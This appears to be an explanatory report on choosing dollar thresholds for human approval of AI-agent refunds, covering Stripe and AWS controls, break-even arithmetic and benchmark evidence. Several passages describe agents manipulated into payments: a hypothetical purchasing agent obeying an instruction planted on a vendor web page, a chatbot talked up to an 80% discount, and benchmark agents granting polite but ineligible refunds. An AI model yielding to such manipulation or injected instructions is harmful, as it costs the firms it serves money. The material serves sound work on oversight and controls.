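# Setting dollar thresholds for human approval of AI-issued refunds

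## How a dollar threshold on AI refunds works

An approval threshold is a dollar limit on the refunds an AI agent may issue without human approval. An AI agent here is a language-model system that talks to customers and can also act in the firm's systems, for example by looking up an order or sending money back to a card. The agent pays refunds below the limit, and software holds those above it until an employee, called the approver, accepts or refuses them.

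A refund is the simplest kind of concession, which is anything of value that a firm gives to settle a complaint. Other kinds include store credit, discounts, waived fees and replacements. Concessions with the same face value cost the firm different amounts. A $50 refund costs $50, while a $50 store credit usually costs less because some customers never spend it. Firms also tend to process different kinds in different parts of their software, so an agent with a $100 limit on refunds may still be able to issue a $200 credit.

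Firms hold larger refunds for human approval because an AI agent will sometimes propose one that the firm should not pay. The customer may have lied or talked the agent into it, or the agent may have misread the order. Shops made cashiers call a manager for large refunds long before language models. But because the same model handles every conversation, a story that works on it once can work hundreds of times before anyone looks at the accounts.

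### Refund agents in late 2026

On November 30, 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, announced new features for Amazon Connect Customer, the software it rents to companies that run customer-service lines. One of them, Resolutions, keeps a single AI agent on a case from start to finish. Wheatley explains in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (2026) that if a customer receives the wrong item, the agent verifies the order, confirms the mistake, generates a return address and issues the refund. As AWS describes it, the agent brings in a person only when the transaction exceeds the company's pre-approved refund limit or the case needs human judgment.

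AWS was already advertising refunds by AI agents a year earlier. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (AWS, 2025) described an agent that looks up an order, processes a refund and updates the customer's record with no human involved, and *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (AWS, 2025) described the same process over the phone. Yet Wheatley writes that before the latest update, the agent had to bring in a person to handle a return, often while the customer waited on hold. Perhaps the earlier tools made automatic refunds possible but few firms switched them on. Product announcements can't confirm this because they describe what the software can do but not how many refunds it processes.

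Adoption figures don't help much either. Sinch, which sells customer-messaging software, reports in *Nearly 9 in 10 companies will have AI talking to customers* (2026) that 88% of companies expect to have AI agents in some of their customer conversations by the end of the year. This vendor figure measures expectations, and most of those conversations may not involve money. Some firms use AI for concessions but leave the decision with staff. At L'Oréal, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), advisers used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. Because a person starts each of those concessions, an approver has less to add.

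*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that most businesses that let agents act alone still have a person approve critical decisions, and that many users feel the waiting defeats the purpose of automation. Wheatley gives no figures for this, but describes the problem fairly. A dollar threshold is a compromise in which people review only the refunds above it.

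### The path of one request

DBOS, a company whose software lets programs resume after a crash, gives a good public example of the whole path in *Reliable Customer Service Agent*, which teaches with code for a sample refund agent. The $1,000 limit is illustrative and may not match what real firms start with, but a working system needs the same steps.

The customer asks for a refund in a chat window. The language model interprets the request and calls a tool, which is ordinary code that the model can run. One tool looks up the order. In a real shop, the agent would then also apply the firm's policy by checking whether the parcel arrived, whether the return window is still open, and whether the customer has already been refunded. The DBOS sample checks only that the order exists.

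Next the agent proposes an amount. The sample agent always refunds the whole order, though a real agent might offer part of the price. The refund tool then compares the order's price with $1,000. If the price is $1,000 or less, the tool marks the order as refunded within seconds. If it is higher, the tool marks the refund as pending, emails an administrator, and returns a message saying that the request needs manual review and that the customer should check the order status later. The refund is now a held request, meaning that the agent has proposed it but no person has decided it. The customer can keep chatting about other things during the review, which DBOS warns "could take hours or even days".

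The administrator's email shows the order number, item, date and price, with an "approve" link that issues the refund and a "reject" link that refuses it. It does not include the conversation, so the administrator can't tell from the email why the customer wants the money. If the administrator does nothing for a week, the code treats the request as rejected, so a refund that nobody looked at ends up with the same status as one that somebody refused.

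Ordinary code outside the model compares the refund with the limit, and this is the most important detail of the design. If a firm instead wrote "never refund more than $1,000" into the model's instructions, the model would have to weigh that text against the customer's messages, and it could get this wrong. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the documentation for a tool that checks agents' actions, gives two reasons for keeping the rule outside the model: agents may misinterpret business rules, and people may manipulate them into bypassing the rules. AWS Greenlight, a newer service still in preview, also enforces a company's rules outside the software that runs the agent, so that the agent cannot change or get around them, as Pogorelec reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

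A dollar threshold can ensure that no single refund above $1,000 goes out without human approval. Because it checks only the amount, it doesn't assess whether a $500 refund is deserved.

### Approval rules at Stripe

Many firms will not write the hold themselves. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, offers it as a setting, and Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lays out the options. An administrator picks an action, such as the creation of a refund, and can attach conditions to it:

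- An amount condition triggers the rule when the refund exceeds a chosen figure.
- An actor condition limits the rule to refunds from particular staff or from agents.
- A rate condition triggers it when too many requests arrive within a set time, which can catch a run of refunds that are each too small to trip the amount condition.

The administrator can join these conditions with "and" or "or". For example, a hypothetical firm might require approval for any refund over $100, or for every refund once the agent has issued more than 20 in an hour.

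The actor condition relies on API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a Stripe account. Stripe's *Restricted API keys* warns that any person or program with an ordinary secret key can do anything in the account, including issue refunds. Stripe lets a firm tag a key as belonging to an agent, and it has default approval rules for refunds and several other sensitive actions requested with tagged keys. The firm can edit or delete these rules. They presumably wouldn't apply to an agent that uses an untagged key.

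When a refund triggers a rule, Stripe sends the agent's software an error and files an approval request. The software can attach a reason, which partly fills the gap in the DBOS email. A reviewer then approves or denies the request on the web or in a phone app. Approval completes the refund with no further step by the agent, and denial changes nothing in the account. Nobody can approve their own request, but the owner of a one-person business can still review the agent's refunds because Stripe treats the agent's key as a separate actor.

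A request that no one approves within 14 days expires. Requests can easily be missed because Stripe emails only the reviewers whom the firm has named individually. A firm that assigns the job to "all support specialists" gets no emails, so somebody has to remember to check. Stripe notifies the firm's software when a request expires, but the firm is responsible for telling the customer.

Stripe's default approval rules for agents also leave out credit notes and changes to a customer's balance, two ways of giving credit, although a firm can add rules for them. Discount codes are not on the list of actions that can require approval, so a firm whose agent issues them needs a control outside these approval rules.

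Each rule can either require approval or block the action outright. AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives an example of blocking, in which the developer writes a rule that permits refunds under $1,000 and then tests it. The rule allows a $500 refund but denies a $2,000 one. The tutorial sets up no queue or reviewer for denied refunds, so a customer who is owed $2,000 won't receive it unless the firm builds a handoff to staff.

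Blocking takes no approver's time and keeps no one waiting. But it refuses every large refund, deserved or not, so it suits things an agent should never do, like refunding more than the customer paid. Approval suits refunds that are usually right but expensive when wrong. A firm may well want to require approval for mid-sized refunds and block anything larger. Stripe allows only one active rule per action, which seems to rule out doing this with two Stripe rules, but a separate check like the one from AWS could enforce the upper limit. The AWS tool can also make an action depend on earlier events in the same session. AWS's examples are requiring an approval before a transfer and keeping a running total under a budget.

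### Holding the promise as well as the payment

All of these controls apply only to payments, so the agent can still tell a customer "your $400 refund is on its way" while the request waits for approval. The firm can be liable for that statement even if it never approves the refund.

The standard case is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could fly first and claim the reduced fare afterward. DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* notes that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which did not allow this. Moffatt applied in time, with a death certificate, but the airline refused.

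Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found the airline responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's statements, according to Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store*. It awarded C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*). Interest and fees brought the total to C$812, according to Fox Business' *Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong info*. The chatbot described a refund but never issued one, so a limit on payments would have made no difference.

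The ruling is well known but narrow. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, as McKeen notes in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* (2024), and its decisions do not bind courts elsewhere. Negligent misrepresentation makes a firm pay for the harm caused by a careless statement, but it does not make the firm keep every promise its chatbot invents. Hinojosa argues that courts should go further and apply the doctrine of apparent authority to chatbots. Under that doctrine, a business is responsible for what it led customers to believe its agent could do, whatever the agent's actual powers were.

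Hinojosa also describes a case that shows the difference between controlling what a chatbot pays out and controlling what it promises, though it comes from a Reddit post and nobody seems to have confirmed it. A customer of a small British shop reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to raise a discount, got to 80%, and received a code. The checkout refused the code, so the control on money worked, but the owner still had to return a deposit, cancel an order worth thousands of pounds, and deal with a customer to whom the chatbot had made an offer.

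Promises from human staff cause the same trouble. Elliott's *Help! Amazon said "yes" to a $179 refund* (2026) describes an Amazon representative, apparently a person, who told a customer in writing that $179 would arrive within 48 hours. Amazon then refused to pay because the refund broke its policy. After Elliott stepped in, Amazon paid the $179 and added a $50 credit.

The agent should submit the refund before it says anything about the outcome, and it should describe a held request as held. Even then, the wording needs its own control. In the DBOS sample, the notice about manual review goes back to the language model, which writes the reply that the customer reads. The code therefore controls the refund but only guides the reply. A firm can control the wording by sending a fixed message whenever software holds a refund, or by checking outgoing messages for amounts above the limit.

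### What the number has to balance

Lowering the threshold tends to raise four quantities at once. Loss prevented is the money that approvers stop from going out as unwarranted refunds. Approver labor is the paid time spent on reviews, most of which may go to legitimate requests. Delay is the time a held request waits, which leads to repeat contacts, payment disputes and lost customers. Wrongful refusals are refunds that the firm should have paid but an approver turned down. Because the benefit and the drawbacks rise together, choosing a threshold starts from the break-even amount, the refund size at which the loss a review is expected to prevent equals the cost of the review.

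## The refund size at which a review pays for itself

Suppose an AI agent proposes a refund of x dollars. The firm can pay it at once or have an approver look at it first, and the choice depends on six numbers:

- q is the unwarranted rate, the share of refunds the agent would pay that the firm should not.
- d is the catch rate, the share of unwarranted refunds that an approver refuses after seeing them.
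- v is the share of an unwarranted refund's face value that the firm truly loses by paying it.
- c is the labor cost of one review.
- w is the delay cost of one held request.
- f is the expected cost of wrongful refusals, averaged over all reviews.

If the firm pays at once, it expects to lose q·v·x. With a review, approvers still miss a share (1 − d) of the unwarranted refunds, so the expected loss falls to q·(1 − d)·v·x, but the firm also bears c + w + f. The review is worth doing when the fall in losses is larger than this cost:

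q·d·v·x > c + w + f

Solving for x gives the break-even amount:

break-even amount = (c + w + f) / (q·d·v)

The formula doesn't include how many refunds the firm handles or how large they usually are. Those facts determine how much money is at stake, but two firms with the same six inputs have the same break-even amount even if one is a thousand times bigger.

### An invented firm with a $250 break-even amount

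The firm in this example is hypothetical, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. There is little published evidence on real values of q and d, so the $250 result is not a recommendation.

The firm's agent would pay 10,000 refund requests a month, worth $715,000 in total. Of these requests, 3% are unwarranted (q), and approvers catch 60% of the unwarranted ones they see (d). The firm loses the full amount of each unwarranted refund it pays (v = 1). A review takes five minutes of an approver's time at $36 an hour, or $3.00 (c). Delay costs another $1.00 per held request (w). Wrongful refusals add $0.50 (f), which would be the average if one review in 100 ended in a wrongful refusal that cost $50.

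So a review costs $4.50 in all. On average it saves 1.8 cents per dollar of refund, because 3% × 60% × 1 = 1.8%, and dividing $4.50 by 0.018 gives $250. In the invented firm, the value of a single review changes with the size of the refund like this:

| Refund size | Requests a month | Average refund | Loss prevented per review | Gain or loss per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $25 | 4,000 | $15 | $0.27 | −$4.23 |
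| $25–50 | 2,500 | $35 | $0.63 | −$3.87 |
| $50–100 | 2,000 | $70 | $1.26 | −$3.24 |
| $100–250 | 1,000 | $150 | $2.70 | −$1.80 |
| $250–1,000 | 450 | $450 | $8.10 | +$3.60 |
| Over $1,000 | 50 | $1,500 | $27.00 | +$22.50 |

Adding these up gives the monthly result for each possible approval threshold. Review cost here includes labor, delay and wrongful refusals.

| Approval threshold | Reviews a month | Review cost | Loss prevented | Difference |
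|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50 | $225 | $1,350 | +$1,125 |
| $250 | 500 | $2,250 | $4,995 | +$2,745 |
| $100 | 1,500 | $6,750 | $7,695 | +$945 |
| $50 | 3,500 | $15,750 | $10,215 | −$5,535 |
| $25 | 6,000 | $27,000 | $11,790 | −$15,210 |
| $0 | 10,000 | $45,000 | $12,870 | −$32,130 |

The $250 threshold does best because every review of a refund above $250 gains money and every review of a smaller one loses money. With a $100 threshold, the 1,000 reviews of refunds between $100 and $250 lose $1,800 a month, but reviews of larger refunds gain enough to leave an overall surplus of $945. A manager who checks only the overall surplus would keep the $100 threshold. It's better to check whether reviewing the smallest refunds above the threshold still pays for itself.

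The firm's average refund is $71.50, and reviewing a refund of that size prevents only $1.29 of loss. Someone who worked from the average would conclude that the firm shouldn't review any refunds, and the firm would give up $2,745 a month.

Without reviews, the firm would pay out $21,450 a month in unwarranted refunds, and even the best threshold, $250, stops less than a quarter of that. Of the remaining $16,455, about $13,100 goes out in refunds too small to review and about $3,300 in large ones that approvers accept by mistake. Lowering the threshold to $100 would cost the firm $1.67 for each extra dollar it saved. Faster reviews would help more. If a better screen let approvers decide in two minutes instead of five, a review would cost $2.70 and the break-even amount would fall to $150.

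The break-even amount is sensitive to the inputs, especially those in the denominator. If only 1.5% of refunds are unwarranted, it doubles to $500, and if 6% are, it halves to $125. A firm that counts wages but leaves out delay and wrongful refusals gets $167, and so reviews too many refunds.

### Reviewer errors and refunds too small to review

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives much the same rule for banks that screen payments. In its model, an investigation has a fixed cost and a missed fraud costs the bank the whole payment, so the bank should investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds the investigation cost divided by the payment amount. The paper's example is a €1,000 payment with a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through has an expected loss of €100 and investigating costs perhaps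 €10, so the bank should investigate even though the payment is probably legitimate.

This version assumes that an investigation never misses a fraud. With perfect approvers, the invented firm's break-even amount would be $150 instead of $250.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, allows for reviewers who make mistakes. The setting is software that reads figures off invoices and bank statements, and the question is when a person should check a figure. Let p be the probability that the software read it correctly, L the loss from an error, c the full cost of a review, and r the probability that the figure is still wrong after review. Accepting the figure has an expected cost of (1 − p)·L, and reviewing it has an expected cost of c + r·L. Review is cheaper when

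p < 1 − r − c/L

Lonkar calls this the loss-sensitive review condition. It looks different from the refund rule mainly because p is the chance of being right, while q is the chance of being wrong. Both give the same answer for the invented firm. For a $250 refund, the chance that an unwarranted refund gets past the approver is 3% × 40%, or 1.2%, and the review costs 1.8% of the amount. The right-hand side is then 97%, which equals the agent's accuracy, so the firm is indifferent between reviewing the refund and paying it without review.

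Lonkar's version also shows when review can never pay for itself. If r and c/L add up to 1 or more, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and no probability can be below it. For the invented firm, this happens with refunds of $7.50 or less. Even if every $7.50 refund were unwarranted, approvers would catch 60% of them and save an average of $4.50 per review, which is what a review costs. Review is also pointless at any amount if r is as high as the original error rate, because the reviewer then fixes nothing. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often either case arises.

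*Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026) gives a more concrete example of reviews that cost more than the payments they protect. It studies AI agents that buy online services for fractions of a cent. The median payment in its production data was $0.007, so a review at an assumed $1.00 costs 143 times as much. In a test on synthetic traffic, running the paper's fraud detector and reviewing the payments it flagged cost $138, including $123 for the reviews, to protect $18 of payments.

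Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point near a median payment of five cents and conclude that the problem disappears for payments in dollars. Their result offers a refund manager little reassurance, because they compare the cost of the whole fraud operation with the full value of the payments. That test is much easier to pass than one comparing the cost of reviews with the losses those reviews prevent. By the stricter test, reviewing a $70 refund at the invented firm still loses money.

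Their practical suggestion does carry over. They argue that when amounts are this small, a person should examine the agent once enough evidence has built up against it, rather than examine each payment. The invented firm loses $1,800 a month on unwarranted refunds under $25, and reviewing all refunds that small one at a time would cost $18,000. Having an employee spend a few hours a month looking through them for repeated stories would cost far less, though these figures don't show how much that would recover.

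### When one mistake leads to others

The break-even formula treats every refund as separate, but an AI agent that misreads a policy once may keep misreading it all month. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a purchasing agent that can place orders of up to 50,000 rupees without approval. A vendor's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows it and places forty orders with that vendor at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. Each order is small enough not to need approval.

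Their model asks what share of an agent's actions should go without review. Call that share a. Each review costs c_r, and each unreviewed action causes expected harm h. The harm grows as more actions go unreviewed, at a rate β, because errors feed on other errors that nobody has caught. The expected cost per action is

T(a) = c_r·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + β·a)

When β is zero, errors don't spread and the best choice is all or nothing. The firm should review everything if h is greater than c_r, and nothing if it is smaller. When errors do spread, the best choice can lie in between, at

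a* = (c_r − h) / (2·β·h)

For example, with β at 1.5, the best share to leave unreviewed is 78% when harm is 30% of the review cost and 8% when harm is 80% of it. The book describes the 30% case as "a third", but exactly a third would give 67%, so the result is sensitive to small changes in the inputs.

The book's conclusion that full autonomy doesn't pay once errors spread is also slightly too strong. By the book's own formula, full autonomy still has the lowest cost when c_r is at least h·(1 + 2β). With β at 1.5, this is true whenever harm is no more than a quarter of the review cost.

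The invented firm is close to this line. Reviewing its average refund costs $4.50 and prevents $1.29 of loss. If β were 1.5, the firm would review about 17% of requests under the formula, compared with 5% under a $250 threshold. If β were below about 1.25, it would review none. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated these parameters, and they use 1.5 only as an illustration. The model also treats all actions as alike, so it can help the firm decide how many refunds to review but not which ones.

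A simpler way to handle spreading errors is to add the later losses to the break-even rule. Suppose that whenever an approver catches an unwarranted refund, the firm fixes a fault that would have caused one more of the same size. Each catch is then worth twice as much, and the invented firm's break-even amount falls from $250 to $125. If each fix prevents four more such refunds, the break-even amount is $50. The lower amounts apply only if approvers report the fault and somebody corrects it, because rejecting a refund stops only that refund.

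Errors that spread are therefore a reason to lower the threshold, but a lower threshold may not be the best response to them. An hourly limit like Stripe's rate condition would detect a burst of similar refunds without anyone reviewing each one.

Darapaneni and colleagues also borrow a spending cap from information security. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should never spend more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it. Exceeding the cap is a useful warning sign, but the cap can't be used to find the right threshold. With a $100 threshold, the invented firm's reviews cost 31% of its unwarranted refunds, which is under the cap, yet the firm is $1,800 a month worse off than at $250.

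### When one dollar limit is the wrong rule

A single dollar limit works well if the expected loss rises with the size of the refund, because the firm then doesn't need to estimate how suspicious each request is. The expected loss rises with size when large and small refunds are equally likely to be unwarranted. It can also rise when large refunds are somewhat less likely to be unwarranted. For example, a refund twice the size has a higher expected loss if it is more than half as likely to be unwarranted.

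The limit fails when some small refunds are much riskier than larger ones. Solving the formula for the share of refunds that are unwarranted shows how much riskier they must be. At the invented firm, reviewing $1,500 refunds pays for itself if more than 0.5% of them are unwarranted. That share must exceed 5% for $150 refunds and 21% for $35 refunds.

Suppose a customer who has already had five refunds this month asks for $70, saying a parcel never arrived, and 15% of requests like this are unwarranted. A review would cost $4.50 and prevent $6.30 of loss on average. Another customer asks for $450 for a parcel that the carrier confirms it lost, and only 1% of requests like this are unwarranted. A review would again cost $4.50 but prevent only $2.70 of loss on average. With a $250 threshold, the AI would pay the first request automatically and hold the second for review, even though only the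 first is worth reviewing.

The firm can fix this by applying the same formula to each group. The limit would be $50 for customers with many recent refunds and $750 for losses the carrier has confirmed. This requires a decent estimate of the share of unwarranted refunds in each group, and a firm that has reviewed only a few dozen cases won't have one.

The same reasoning determines which refunds approvers should review first when they have little time. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a paper on environmental uses of AI, shows that a firm with capacity for a fixed number of reviews should choose the cases with the largest expected saving and stop when the saving reaches zero. Approvers should therefore sort refunds by amount times risk, or by amount alone if every refund carries the same risk.

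Even that can go wrong for large amounts. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. The paper rejects multiplying price by fraud probability and investigating everything above a cutoff, because that would hold up almost every expensive order, including those from honest customers. Its rule also counts the profit on an honest order and the cost of annoying the customer. In its example, an honest order earns 10% of its price and a fraudulent one loses the other 90%, so an order with less than a 10% chance of fraud goes through whatever its price.

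This happens because the *FraudFox* formula counts an honest order under investigation as a lost sale, so the cost of a false alarm grows with the price. The comparison isn't exact, because refund reviews usually end with the customer getting paid, but it exposes a weakness in the invented firm's flat $0.50 for wrongful refusals. A customer wrongly refused $1,500 will probably be angrier than one wrongly refused $15. Suppose approvers wrongly refuse one good refund in every 100 reviews, and each refusal costs the firm twice the refund in lost business. Reviews then lose about 2 cents per dollar of refund and save 1.8 cents, so they would lose money at any dollar threshold. A firm should check what its wrongful refusals cost on large refunds, since reviewing those seems most worthwhile.

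The catch rate may not stay constant either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human reviewers who become less reliable as they receive more cases, so the best cutoff depends on how much work it creates. At the invented firm, a $100 threshold produces three times as many reviews as a $250 threshold. If the extra work lowered the catch rate from 60% to 50%, the $945 surplus at $100 would become a loss of about $340. Approvers would also catch fewer large unwarranted refunds.

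### Letting the agent decide when to ask

A firm could also drop the fixed limit and let the AI agent judge which refunds need human review. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested this kind of judgment in eight language models. The tasks included predicting whether guests would cancel hotel bookings and whether a lender would approve a loan. The researchers told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases. The model made its own prediction and then chose whether to act on it or hand the case to a person.

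If the human reviewer never makes mistakes, the model should hand over a case when its chance of being wrong is greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. For a $4.50 review of a $1,500 refund, that threshold is 0.3%, so the model should hand over the case if it is less than 99.7% likely to be correct.

The models' actual cutoffs varied widely. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to ask when the accuracy was about 53%. Two other models were so cautious that their estimated cutoffs were above 100%. Neither size nor model family predicted a model's cutoff, so a firm that switched models could change its approval policy without meaning to.

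Instructions helped some models more than others. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that an error was four times as bad as asking raised its share of correct choices only from 62% to 64%. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both the instruction and the reasoning. After training on worked examples, Qwen3.5-9B chose almost perfectly when the researchers supplied the accuracy figure, but its score fell to about 84% without it.

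These models are fairly small and well behind the best ones available in late 2026, and none of the tasks involved refunds. Newer models may do better, but a refund agent usually has no reliable accuracy figure, and the customer is trying to influence its judgment. It seems sensible to let the agent send requests below the threshold to approvers when its confidence is low, while code outside the model still holds everything above it for approval.

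### The economics of checking only large claims

Costly state verification is an economic theory of why insurers and lenders check some claims and take others on trust. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a person who wants insurance against a possible loss. Only that person sees the size of the loss, and the insurer can learn it only through a check that costs money. Before any loss occurs, the two agree on the conditions for a check and how much the insurer will pay.

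The agreement has to work even if the policyholder is willing to lie. The insurer must pay the same amount for every loss it doesn't check, because otherwise the policyholder would report whichever of those losses paid the most. Checks are expensive, so they are worthwhile only for large losses, where insurance helps most. Townsend proves that, under certain conditions, the best agreement of this kind has a single cutoff. The insurer checks and compensates losses above it and pays nothing for losses below it, much like the deductible on a car insurance policy.

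An approval threshold resembles this cutoff, except that a customer can gain by lying about a loss below it. An insurer won't pay for a loss smaller than the deductible, so nobody gains by inventing one. An AI agent does pay refunds below its threshold, and the amount can depend on what the customer tells it. If a $200 lamp arrives with a scratch that deserves a $20 partial refund, the customer can claim that it arrived in pieces, and the agent may refund all $200 without any person looking at the claim. The customer can't gain more than the price of the order, but can still exaggerate the damage up to that limit.

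Cheap automatic checks are a good response to this. In Townsend's model, the insurer would check every claim if checking were free. Software can look up a delivery record or a customer's past refunds for almost nothing, so the firm has little reason to limit those lookups to refunds above the threshold. The $4.50 review needs a dollar threshold because it takes a person's time and makes the customer wait.

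The break-even rule also leaves out deterrence, which the theory includes. Checks in Townsend's model are always accurate, and nobody lies because nobody can gain by it. An insurer that judged these checks by how many false claims they caught would find none and might conclude that the checks were useless. If it then stopped checking, it would start receiving false claims. The invented firm's tables likewise count the unwarranted refunds that approvers refuse, but not the ones that customers never request because they expect a review.

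This omission makes reviews look less valuable than they are. However, the tables use an unwarranted rate of 3% for every refund size and threshold, while customers who learn the threshold may keep their false claims just below it. Townsend shows that checking some claims at random can work better than a fixed cutoff.

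## How much loss a review prevents

Reviewing a refund saves the firm, on average, a fraction q·d·v of the refund's value, where q is the rate of unwarranted refunds, d is the rate at which reviewers catch them, and v is the share of the money the firm would otherwise lose. At the invented firm, this is 1.8 cents per dollar refunded. A real firm can find published figures that look like q, though most of them measure something else. It will probably have to work out d and v itself.

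Unwarranted refunds come from fraud, persuasion or error. In persuasion, unlike fraud, the customer may be telling the truth but talks the agent into an exception that the policy doesn't allow. In an error, the agent makes a mistake without pressure from the customer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates persuasion from error when it scores customer-service agents. It counts refunding more than the customer paid as a financial mistake, and giving in to an emotional appeal or a threat to complain as a circumvented policy. Retail surveys cover fraud, and tests of AI agents mostly cover persuasion and error, so a firm needs both sources to estimate q.

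### Fraud by customers

The National Retail Federation (NRF), a trade group for American retailers, puts fraudulent returns at 9% of all returns. The figure comes from NRF and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), which surveyed 358 people who work in e-commerce at large merchants. Merchants that track return fraud estimated the percentage themselves. The figure includes empty boxes, swapped items and overstated quantities, but not wardrobing (using something and then returning it) or bracketing (ordering several sizes or colors and planning to return most of them). Happy Returns, which UPS owns, sells a returns service that it advertises partly as a way to prevent fraud.

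Appriss Retail, which sells software for controlling returns and theft, analyzed returns linked to 250 million customer identifiers. It announced in February 2026 that retailers lost $100 billion to return fraud and abuse in 2025, or 14.2% of the $706 billion of merchandise customers returned. Abuse accounted for about 12% and fraud for 2%. In the announcement, the company calls these shares of "returns-related loss", but the dollar amounts fit only if they are shares of everything returned. It also doesn't explain there how it distinguishes fraud from abuse. Appriss Retail's *2024 Consumer Returns Report* gave a combined figure of 15.14% for 2024.

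The threshold depends heavily on the definition chosen. With the invented firm's other inputs, the break-even amount is $375 if q is 2%, $83 if it is 9%, and $53 if it is 14.2%. A firm should count whatever its own policy forbids. If it doesn't accept worn clothes, a refund for a worn dress is unwarranted, whether or not the return would be called fraud. If it accepts any unworn item within 30 days, refunds for bracketing within those terms don't count as unwarranted, even though they are expensive.

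None of these percentages measures q, however. Only 19% of the returned merchandise in Appriss Retail's data was both bought and returned online, and a chat agent often handles claims where nothing is returned, such as a missing parcel. People may lie about those more or less often than they do at a store counter. Also, q counts only refunds that the agent would pay. If the agent checks the delivery record and rejects a false claim, the attempted fraud never reaches an approver and doesn't belong in q.

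Surveys of shoppers need even more care, because the share of shoppers who admit to fraud can be much higher than the share of returns that are fraudulent. In NRF and Happy Returns' survey of 2,006 people who had returned an online purchase, 20% admitted sending back a decoy instead of the real item in the past year. Gen Z shoppers averaged 7.7 returns of online purchases and baby boomers 4.8, so if everyone who admitted to a decoy sent just one, decoys would make up roughly 3–4% of returns.

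A third vendor, ReBound Returns, which manages returns for retailers, found £29 million of "potentially fraudulent" returns over 11 months, according to *ReBound Returns' analysis reveals £29m losses from retail returns fraud* (Singsit, 2026). Retail Times' *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* (2026) covers the same analysis. Both headlines describe the full amount as lost, but some of the flagged returns may have been honest. The total also can't be turned into a percentage without the value of the million orders.

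Return fraud seems to be growing. Chain Drug Review's *Retail crime shifts from shoplifting to fraud, NRF finds* covers a 2026 survey, sponsored by Sensormatic Solutions, in which 66 retail companies reported less shoplifting and more fraud in 2025. In Happy Returns' internal data for 2026, published by NRF (2026), nearly one in five fraudulent orders came from organized networks. These networks reuse their methods, so catching one of their refunds may help the firm stop others.

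### Persuasion and errors by the agent

*Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how easily agents pay. In one part of the test, six AI models read the documents of a simulated airline and each built six versions of a customer-service agent, 36 in all. Every agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also played the customers.

The agents often approved polite requests that they should have refused, although they resisted crude attacks. When a customer's message contained an openly planted command to issue a $500 credit, the agents paid it in none of 144 attempts. But 27 of the 36 agents compensated a customer who asked politely and whose cancelled flight didn't qualify, and 34 of 36 refunded a booking for a relative who had no authority over it. Missing policy information explains little of this, because 23 of the 31 agents whose files contained the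 compensation rule still paid the compensation.

Only six agents handled the compensation request fully correctly, and they all came from two of the six designs. Devanathan and colleagues note that most of the agents that refused went through a checklist of conditions before deciding whether to pay. One calculated that the airline had cancelled 119 hours before departure, but the rule required less than 72 hours' notice for compensation.

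Agents also overpaid customers who had misspoken. In another case, a customer said that two passengers had flown on a delayed flight and was going to correct this to one in the next message. In 125 of 141 recorded conversations, the agent's first credit covered both passengers. The agent usually closed the conversation before the customer could correct the number.

These rates are much higher than q because the researchers wrote the requests to be ineligible. They show how often an agent pays when it shouldn't, while q is the share of its payments that it shouldn't have made. To get from one to the other, a firm also needs to know how often customers make ineligible requests. Let e be that share, p the share of ineligible requests that the agent pays, and g the share of legitimate ones that it pays. Then

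q = e·p / (e·p + (1 − e)·g)

Suppose 4% of requests are ineligible, and the agent pays 75% of those and every legitimate request. Then q is 3%, the same as at the invented firm. If a better agent paid only 10% of the ineligible requests, q would drop to 0.4% and the break-even amount would rise from $250 to about $1,800, so the firm would need very few reviews. A checklist in ordinary code might therefore save more money than a lower threshold, at least against persuasion and error, though it would help less against a customer whose lie passes every check.

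Newer models may do better, but their results vary. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models three times on each of 41 office tasks, six of which covered refunds and order support. On those six tasks, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol committed no violations in 18 runs each, while Claude Opus 5.5 committed violations in 12 of 18. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had almost identical scores over all 41 tasks, at 22% each, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to how it handles refunds.

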